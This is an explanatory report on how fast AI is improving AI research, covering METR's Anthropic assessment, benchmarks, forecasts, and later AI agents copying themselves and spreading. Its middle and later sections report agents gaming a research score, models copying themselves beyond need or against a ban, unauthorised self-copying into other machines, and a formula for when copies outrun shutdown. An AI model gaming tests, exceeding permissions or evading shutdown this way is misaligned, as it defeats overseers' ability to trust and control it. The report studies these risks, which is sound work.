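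Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, so they also suit reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. The November update adds tasks that need more judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to measure is a large part of research, so a long time horizon on checkable tasks may exaggerate what AI can contribute to its own development.

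### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its expected score. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, using cases where different models took the same tests.

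Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch intends a rise from 140 to 150 to be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Developers can inflate their models' scores by training for particular tests.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That is higher than Epoch's earlier trend predicted, though it is only one model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. An overall score can hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch gave Astra 166 overall at that time and 169 later, so gaps of a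 few points may come from the measurement.

The record score rose almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 and finds a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI systems could do little research then, so a new training method is a more likely cause than the research loop. In a longer analysis, Epoch AI warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

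It is hard to tell from public models whether the pace has risen again since then. The table compares two ways of splitting the record into an earlier and a later period.

| From | To | Points gained | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 20 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 24 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
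| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 12 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 20 | 11.7 | 1.7 |

In the first pair of rows, progress sped up by less than a tenth. In the second pair, it sped up by about 60%, because OpenAI's o1 was unusually good for its date and made progress over the following year look slow. A convincing estimate needs many models, including unreleased ones.

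### The same progress on three scales

Whether AI ability appears to grow exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess programs. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains five points on the index every four months. The last column gives their scores on a single test, calculated with the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses.

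| Month | Index | Time horizon | Score on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 hours | 12% |
| 4 | 155 | 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 | 160 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 16 hours | 73% |
| 16 | 170 | 32 hours | 88% |
| 20 | 175 | 64 hours | 95% |

The three columns describe the same models, but the index rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the test score seems to level off after a year. Real models have roughly followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 on the index and had a time horizon of about five hours, while GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and had a horizon of about 40 hours. The horizon therefore doubled three times over about 19 points, or about once every six points.

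The choice of scale matters less for detecting a change of pace. If the imaginary models started gaining five points every two months, the line would become twice as steep and the doubling time would halve, so both measures would show the speed-up. But if points near the top of the index are easier to gain than those lower down, the line could get steeper without any real acceleration. Evidence from outside the tests would help, such as how long a research team takes to find an improvement of a given size, but companies rarely publish it.

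### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine such data in 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. The data covered unreleased models too, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

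The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

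Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

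METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at the company told METR there were "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

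Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can follow how METR arrived at 1.9, but they have to trust its judgement on the 80% and on the absence of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence might not settle these questions.

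METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. These pressures could have softened its criticism, but they don't explain a high estimate, because METR went further than Anthropic had in public.

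In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a true factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

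Comparing two periods can't show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic might have moved once to a higher but steady pace, or it might be early in a continuing acceleration. Either would give a figure of about two for the past year.

### Code, spending and AI-led research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's new code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). It also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The company used ratings from its own models for that estimate, and people still supervised the work.

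Patel also cites OpenAI's data on coding agents. The 10% of its researchers who use AI most increased their agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. This measures an input to research, and a company with plenty of compute might let its staff keep increasing their use of agents long after the extra use brings little benefit.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and more investment in the organisation. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called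 recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are compatible if AI research is getting harder. AI might then do a large and growing part of the work while overall progress stays at the same pace, much as chip companies needed more and more engineers to sustain Moore's law. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the company may have learned something new in the weeks between the two statements.

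The gap between 45 times as much code and about twice the pace also needs explaining. If writing code used to take half of engineers' time and AI now does it instantly, Amdahl's law implies that they can finish only twice as many projects. If each project needs as much code as before, they produce only twice as much code. On these assumptions, most of the extra code must be work nobody would have bothered with before, such as quick trials of less promising ideas. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a large rise in code need not mean an equal rise in research, though others at METR disagree.

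In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) makes a related distinction between speed, the time saved on tasks, and value, what a team or its leaders would find worth having. When people use AI for extra, low-priority tasks, measured speed rises more than value. Value can also rise more than measured speed, if AI helps people do more valuable work that a comparison of task times misses.

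Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring the results. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had previously found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### If the speed-up compounds

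*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the most dramatic reading of METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She first considers how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled.

AI progress comes from training compute and better software. If the two have contributed equally in the past and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on research labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much research labour (3 × 3).

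Cotra gives a range of about four to nine to allow for uncertainty. Adjusting for ideas getting harder to find gives a rough figure of ten. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about twelve. A gain of ten is worth much more than having ten times as many people, because they would duplicate each other's work. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

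The table repeats the two steps for other speeds. It leaves out that last allowance.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

The first three rows cover the range that METR considers believable. At the low end, AI would have multiplied research labour by less than three, making it a useful tool but far from a replacement for researchers. At the high end, it would have multiplied research labour by 25. Cotra's figure of ten therefore depends on an input that METR calls highly uncertain.

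The speed-up compounds because researchers who work faster produce better AI, which speeds them up further. Cotra writes that if this continues, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In the past twelve months, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. If the pace doubled for each further two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on. However many times the pace doubled, the total would stay under one more year.

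That schedule has the same shape as the 1960 population forecast. According to the table, research labour would have to average 49 times its old level for the first six months and 225 times for the next three, and more still because ideas get harder to find. Such jumps are conceivable for software that a company can copy, and Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose more than 26-fold in half a year. But a share cannot exceed 100%, and leading a project does not necessarily mean finishing it sooner. Training a model also takes a minimum amount of time, which would stop the series before its end.

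Compounding would fail earlier if AI could speed up only some kinds of research work. METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI might not yet be able to speed up choosing what to study. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. The public evidence so far is one increase in pace. A second, similar increase over a shorter period would support Cotra's extrapolation far more strongly than another year at the present pace.

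### Naam's case against a runaway

Six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam published the most detailed recent case on the other side, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

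Several observations support that view. Real research is harder than the tests, and increases in impressive measures such as lines of code bring sharply diminishing returns. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and discoveries keep getting harder, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. That observation has held up least well, because METR later found acceleration at Anthropic, although Google's steady index and METR's lower figure for all developers fit Naam's view better.

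Naam and Cotra agree that faster research exhausts easy ideas sooner. They disagree about how much more research each gain in ability produces. That amount also determines whether the returns to software research are high enough for a runaway. Estimates of the loop's current strength differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues put AI's effect on research productivity at about 60% of what the loop would need, a much smaller shortfall than Naam estimates. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and asks for better data.

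In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on the tasks AI completes for their own staff. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of that size would delay the effects of AI progress without changing its growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, doublings on tests will become a worse and worse guide to progress in research. But four months at one company is a short record.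 Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as it became more useful.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's first essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about whether a runaway will happen and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon, even at the present rate of progress. If he is right, AI could reach a dangerous level even if the loop is as weak as Naam thinks.

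### Changed forecasts

Some forecasts had shortened considerably by November. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

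METR's assessment and the companies' figures contributed to the change, but progress in mathematics had a particularly strong effect. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding and new concepts, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, and an AI system can find those by repeatedly combining known ideas and testing them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

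Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His reply works for problems that someone has already stated, and AI research has many of those, such as how to make training cheaper. But testing an idea in AI research can require an expensive training run, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can generate promising ideas for AI research, but weaker evidence that companies can test them as quickly.

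METR's finding also surprised specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration, so the finding changed that view little. Cotra had similarly underestimated growth in ability. In January 2026, Cotra's middle forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By November, the best models had already reached about a work week.

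AI progress is now often compared with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Cotra thinks a naive reading of METR's result implies even shorter timelines than the AI Futures Project has projected. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. In Naam's comparison, however, the tasks AI can handle in the scenario are more than a hundred times as long as those it manages inside OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right, because a company's research can speed up well before AI can reliably handle long tasks alone.

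Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. He finds that if the trend continues, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast and Patel's both rely partly on Anthropic's internal figures, as METR's assessment does, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Similar measurements from other companies would be a more independent check, and the one Google DeepMind published in October showed no significant speed-up.

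## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research and copying itself

Company records show changes from one period to the next, but in that time the company may also have hired people, bought chips or changed its training methods. METR therefore had to estimate how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. Controlled tests avoid much of this guesswork by using a comparison group, such as programmers doing similar tasks without AI, or a problem whose result anyone can score. However, researchers have to choose work small enough to test.

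### Trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of AI-assisted programming, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They gave 16 programmers a total of 246 tasks on projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

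METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for ten people from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals range from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown, so the results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

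For example, suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't speed up the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If programmers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 17%.

The data show signs of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But no reanalysis can include tasks that nobody submitted.

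METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. People who run several AI agents at once also struggle to say how long each task took. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or having each person work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only open-source programming, which is one part of AI research.

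### Research problems with a score

Tests of AI's ability to do AI research usually give AI agents and people the same problem. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, but the results show how much such comparisons can depend on the time allowed.

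In a newer experiment, Anthropic gave its agents far more time to work on a problem from AI safety, where people may one day have to supervise systems more able than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weak AI model teach a stronger one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model gets about 65% right, and a score of 0.97 means it gets about 79%.

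*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the scores that people and AI achieved. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They scored 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favoured the agents in three ways. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked 112. They started with the researchers' versions of the existing methods. They could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

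Results on new problems are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems and found no statistically significant improvement. That test covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it does not show that such ideas always fail at scale.

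The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent skipped the teacher and used the most common answer because it was usually right. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught but had not predicted any of these tricks.

The nine agents worked well together only when each began with a different hint about what to try. Without the hints, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. This fits Trammell's warning about parallel research, although here a few vague hints solved much of the problem.

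### How much of research has a score

Anthropic chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate. It had a single objective score, and each training run took less than two hours. Training a leading model takes months, and nobody can try hundreds of variations at that scale.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. Many problems in AI development do have clear measures of success, which is part of Patel's case for rapid progress. But a method also has to work outside the test in which an agent found it, and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that it may not.

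Wen and colleagues expect the difficult part of research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot game. METR's November tests suggest that models are still bad at designing them. If people have to keep doing this work, it will limit how much AI can speed up research overall, by Amdahl's law.

### A reproduction number for AI agents

The number of AI agents could also grow if agents copied themselves without permission. As in an epidemic, their spread would depend on a *reproduction number*, which here is the average number of copies each agent makes before someone shuts it down, counting only copies that run long enough to make copies of their own.

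In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a race in which AI agents persist if they create working copies faster than people remove them. Suppose each agent creates 0.2 lasting copies a week and survives for four weeks on average. The reproduction number is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agents die out. If they survived for six weeks, the number would be 1.2 and the population would grow. Halving survival time reduces the reproduction number as much as halving the copying rate.

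Agents that pay for their own computing power also have to earn money. Qu and colleagues set the minimum at the point where expected earnings cover the cost of running the model, renting servers, using other services, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. An agent at this point can keep itself running but cannot afford a copy. The reproduction number for an agent that spends its whole surplus on copies is:

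reproduction number = s × (e − c) × L / K

Here e is what the agent earns each week, c is what it costs to run each week, L is the number of weeks before shutdown, K is the cost of setting up one copy, and s is the share of copies that last. The number reaches one when e = c + K / (s × L), so agents need to earn more than their running costs, by a margin that grows when shutdown is faster or copies fail more often.

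Suppose an agent costs $105 a week to run and survives for ten weeks. A copy costs $300 to set up, and half of the copies last.

| Weekly earnings | Surplus over ten weeks | Copies it can afford | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $135 | $300 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $165 | $600 | 2 | 1 |
| $225 | $1,200 | 4 | 2 |

If faster shutdown cut survival to five weeks, even an agent earning $225 would only replace itself.

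Actual earnings have been tiny so far. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with instructions that encouraged them to keep themselves going. None earned enough to survive on a starting balance of $600, so the researchers switched to an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned by itself.

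Humans helped the agents with tasks such as opening accounts and repairing failures. Masumori and colleagues attribute the poor earnings partly to the internet being built for people, with obstacles such as phone verification. They also found that a model can be good at solving a problem it is given but much worse at finding work that would keep it running. Better models may reduce that weakness, and today's best are considerably stronger than those in the experiment.

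Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, in which an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention an AI system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would have a surplus of $32 a week, which gives a reproduction number of about 0.5 under the example's other assumptions. But the agent might not earn that much every week, and writing so many posts may have cost more than $168.

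Growth of this kind would partly limit itself, because thousands of copies offering the same service would push down its price and each would earn less. The limit would be weaker if the copies could find different kinds of work. It would not apply to agents that stole computing power or had a human sponsor. Their spread would depend only on how fast they could copy themselves and how well they could avoid shutdown.

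### Tests of self-copying

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the separate skills that an agent would need to copy itself, including obtaining the model's files and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

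An agent would need to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had one attempt and a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would have a 13% chance of completing the sequence. Repeated attempts would improve its chances but could also attract attention. The tests are simpler than the real tasks, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to without instructions. The UK government said that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

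Models have become much more capable since then, so the 2025 scores probably understate what the best ones can do now. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other machines and copied themselves without authorisation. AI agents have also broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

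Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured the ability to copy separately from the tendency to make too many copies. They tested 21 models as managers of online services. In one task, the service was overloaded and the agent had tools to start more copies of itself, which was a normal way to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B both did so in all ten attempts, so they would look equally risky by success rate alone, but Qwen made more copies than it needed every time and Claude never did.

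More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to copy themselves excessively. Forbidding the use of extra resources reduced the copying in some models. With the ban, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of attempts instead of 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so every time. The ban conflicted with the task of keeping the service running, so the results may reflect how models handle contradictory orders more than any drive to spread. The tests also gave the agents ready access to machines that a rogue agent would first have to rent or break into.

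*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later version of the test in which an automated process repeatedly shrinks the service to free up resources, so the agent faces a continuing threat of shutdown. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), grades models by levels of copying and persistence, so it can detect progress before a model completes the whole process.

### Whether copying agents could evolve

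An average reproduction number below one is reassuring only if all the agents are alike. Suppose 1,000 agents have a reproduction number of 0.8, and a single variant agent has 1.1. After 30 rounds, about one agent of the original type would remain, but there would be about 17 of the variant on average. A single variant agent could easily die out by chance, but a large population would have more opportunities to produce another.

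Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this kind of process could make AI dangerous well before it reaches human level. Evolution needs copying, inheritance, variation and selection, and they argue that current trends in AI may soon bring all four together (from their paper's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems that are better at surviving and spreading leave more copies. In an ecosystem, selection would favour systems that avoid shutdown, even if nobody wanted them to.

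On this view, human-level AI is "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity", and the ability to evolve may matter more. A virus can do enormous harm without any intelligence. Incomplete control could also backfire because the agents that escaped removal would produce the next generation, much as antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria.

AI might evolve much faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, notes that AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that an AI system could also find useful code elsewhere and add it to its own, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

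The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that AI is close to it. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose which AI systems to keep, and mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. This applies even to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents, because people set the tests that determine which versions survive. Boudry compares the many users who modify open-weight models for different purposes to dog breeders with different tastes, who select for many different traits.

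Müller and colleagues object that developers select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control, unlike the traits farmers breed animals for, such as milk or fur. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak for agents, since a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can write code and spend money. Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

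Boudry nevertheless thinks that some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that well-behaved AI could help find and stop the systems that escape. This is a reasonable argument against the risk of extinction but a poor one against the risk of catastrophe, because a disease can kill much of a population and still leave survivors.

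In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, and say that governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That may justify early regulation, but it does not make the worst outcome more likely or show how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for something easier to check. They propose assessing whether a system can:

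- create new instances of itself
- pass on its instructions, memories or code
- change what it passes on
- face pressures that favour some versions over others
- act on the outside world through tools such as browsers and cloud services

The OpenLife agents had most of these properties. They rewrote the files that shaped their next session, used the open internet and worked under a limited budget. But Masumori and colleagues do not report that any of them produced offspring, which natural selection requires.

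### The missing measurements

Nobody has published a measured reproduction number for AI agents in the open world. AISI tests the skills one at a time, Zhang and colleagues supplied the machines, and the OpenLife agents tried to earn a living but did not multiply. The least known quantity is how long unauthorised copies would survive once the machines' owners started looking for them. Cloud companies could help estimate this without anyone releasing an agent, by reporting how quickly they detect and remove other unauthorised software.

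Tests of AI research also don't measure whether AI's discoveries produce models that are better at research, which would create a feedback loop. Anthropic's agents improved a small model that did no research itself. To measure the loop, a developer would have to train a new model using its agents' discoveries, check whether that model made faster progress on similar research problems, and repeat the process over several rounds. A trial in which some research teams worked without AI would separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips and staff, but the developer might struggle to find researchers willing to join those teams.

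## The spread of AI to more users and more developers

Nobody has yet seen AI agents multiply on a large scale without human help, but people are spreading AI quickly in two ways. When someone signs up for ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the model, so it can watch for misuse, close the account or withdraw the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model, no company can do any of this, and one more actor has a capable model of its own. *Proliferation* means growth in the number of such actors, and user numbers are a poor measure of it.

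### People and businesses that use AI

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Paying users increased faster, from about 60 million to more than 100 million. ChatGPT reached one billion users at the end of July, less than four years after its launch, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to reach one billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026).

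This growth is not slowing. ChatGPT added 100 million users in the five months to July and 200 million in the next four. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said the second increase happened within two months. About one person in seven now uses ChatGPT each week, so it still has many people left to reach.

Overall AI use is spreading more slowly. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). At one percentage point per quarter, the share would take almost five years to double. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives averages of 28.8% for the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South, and the gap is widening.

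The best time series on business use of AI comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks 200,000 firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The table shows four of the results reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | Share of US firms using AI | Growth since the row above, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | |
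| 8 March 2026 | 18.9% | 1.3 times |
| 28 June 2026 | 21.7% | 1.6 times |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | 1.6 times |

Single readings can jump by more than a percentage point, so the slow start may be noise. The later growth rate matches the rate under an older, narrower question. Under that question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share is therefore still compounding. If it kept multiplying by 1.6 each year, every firm in the country would use AI by late 2029, so growth has to slow before then.

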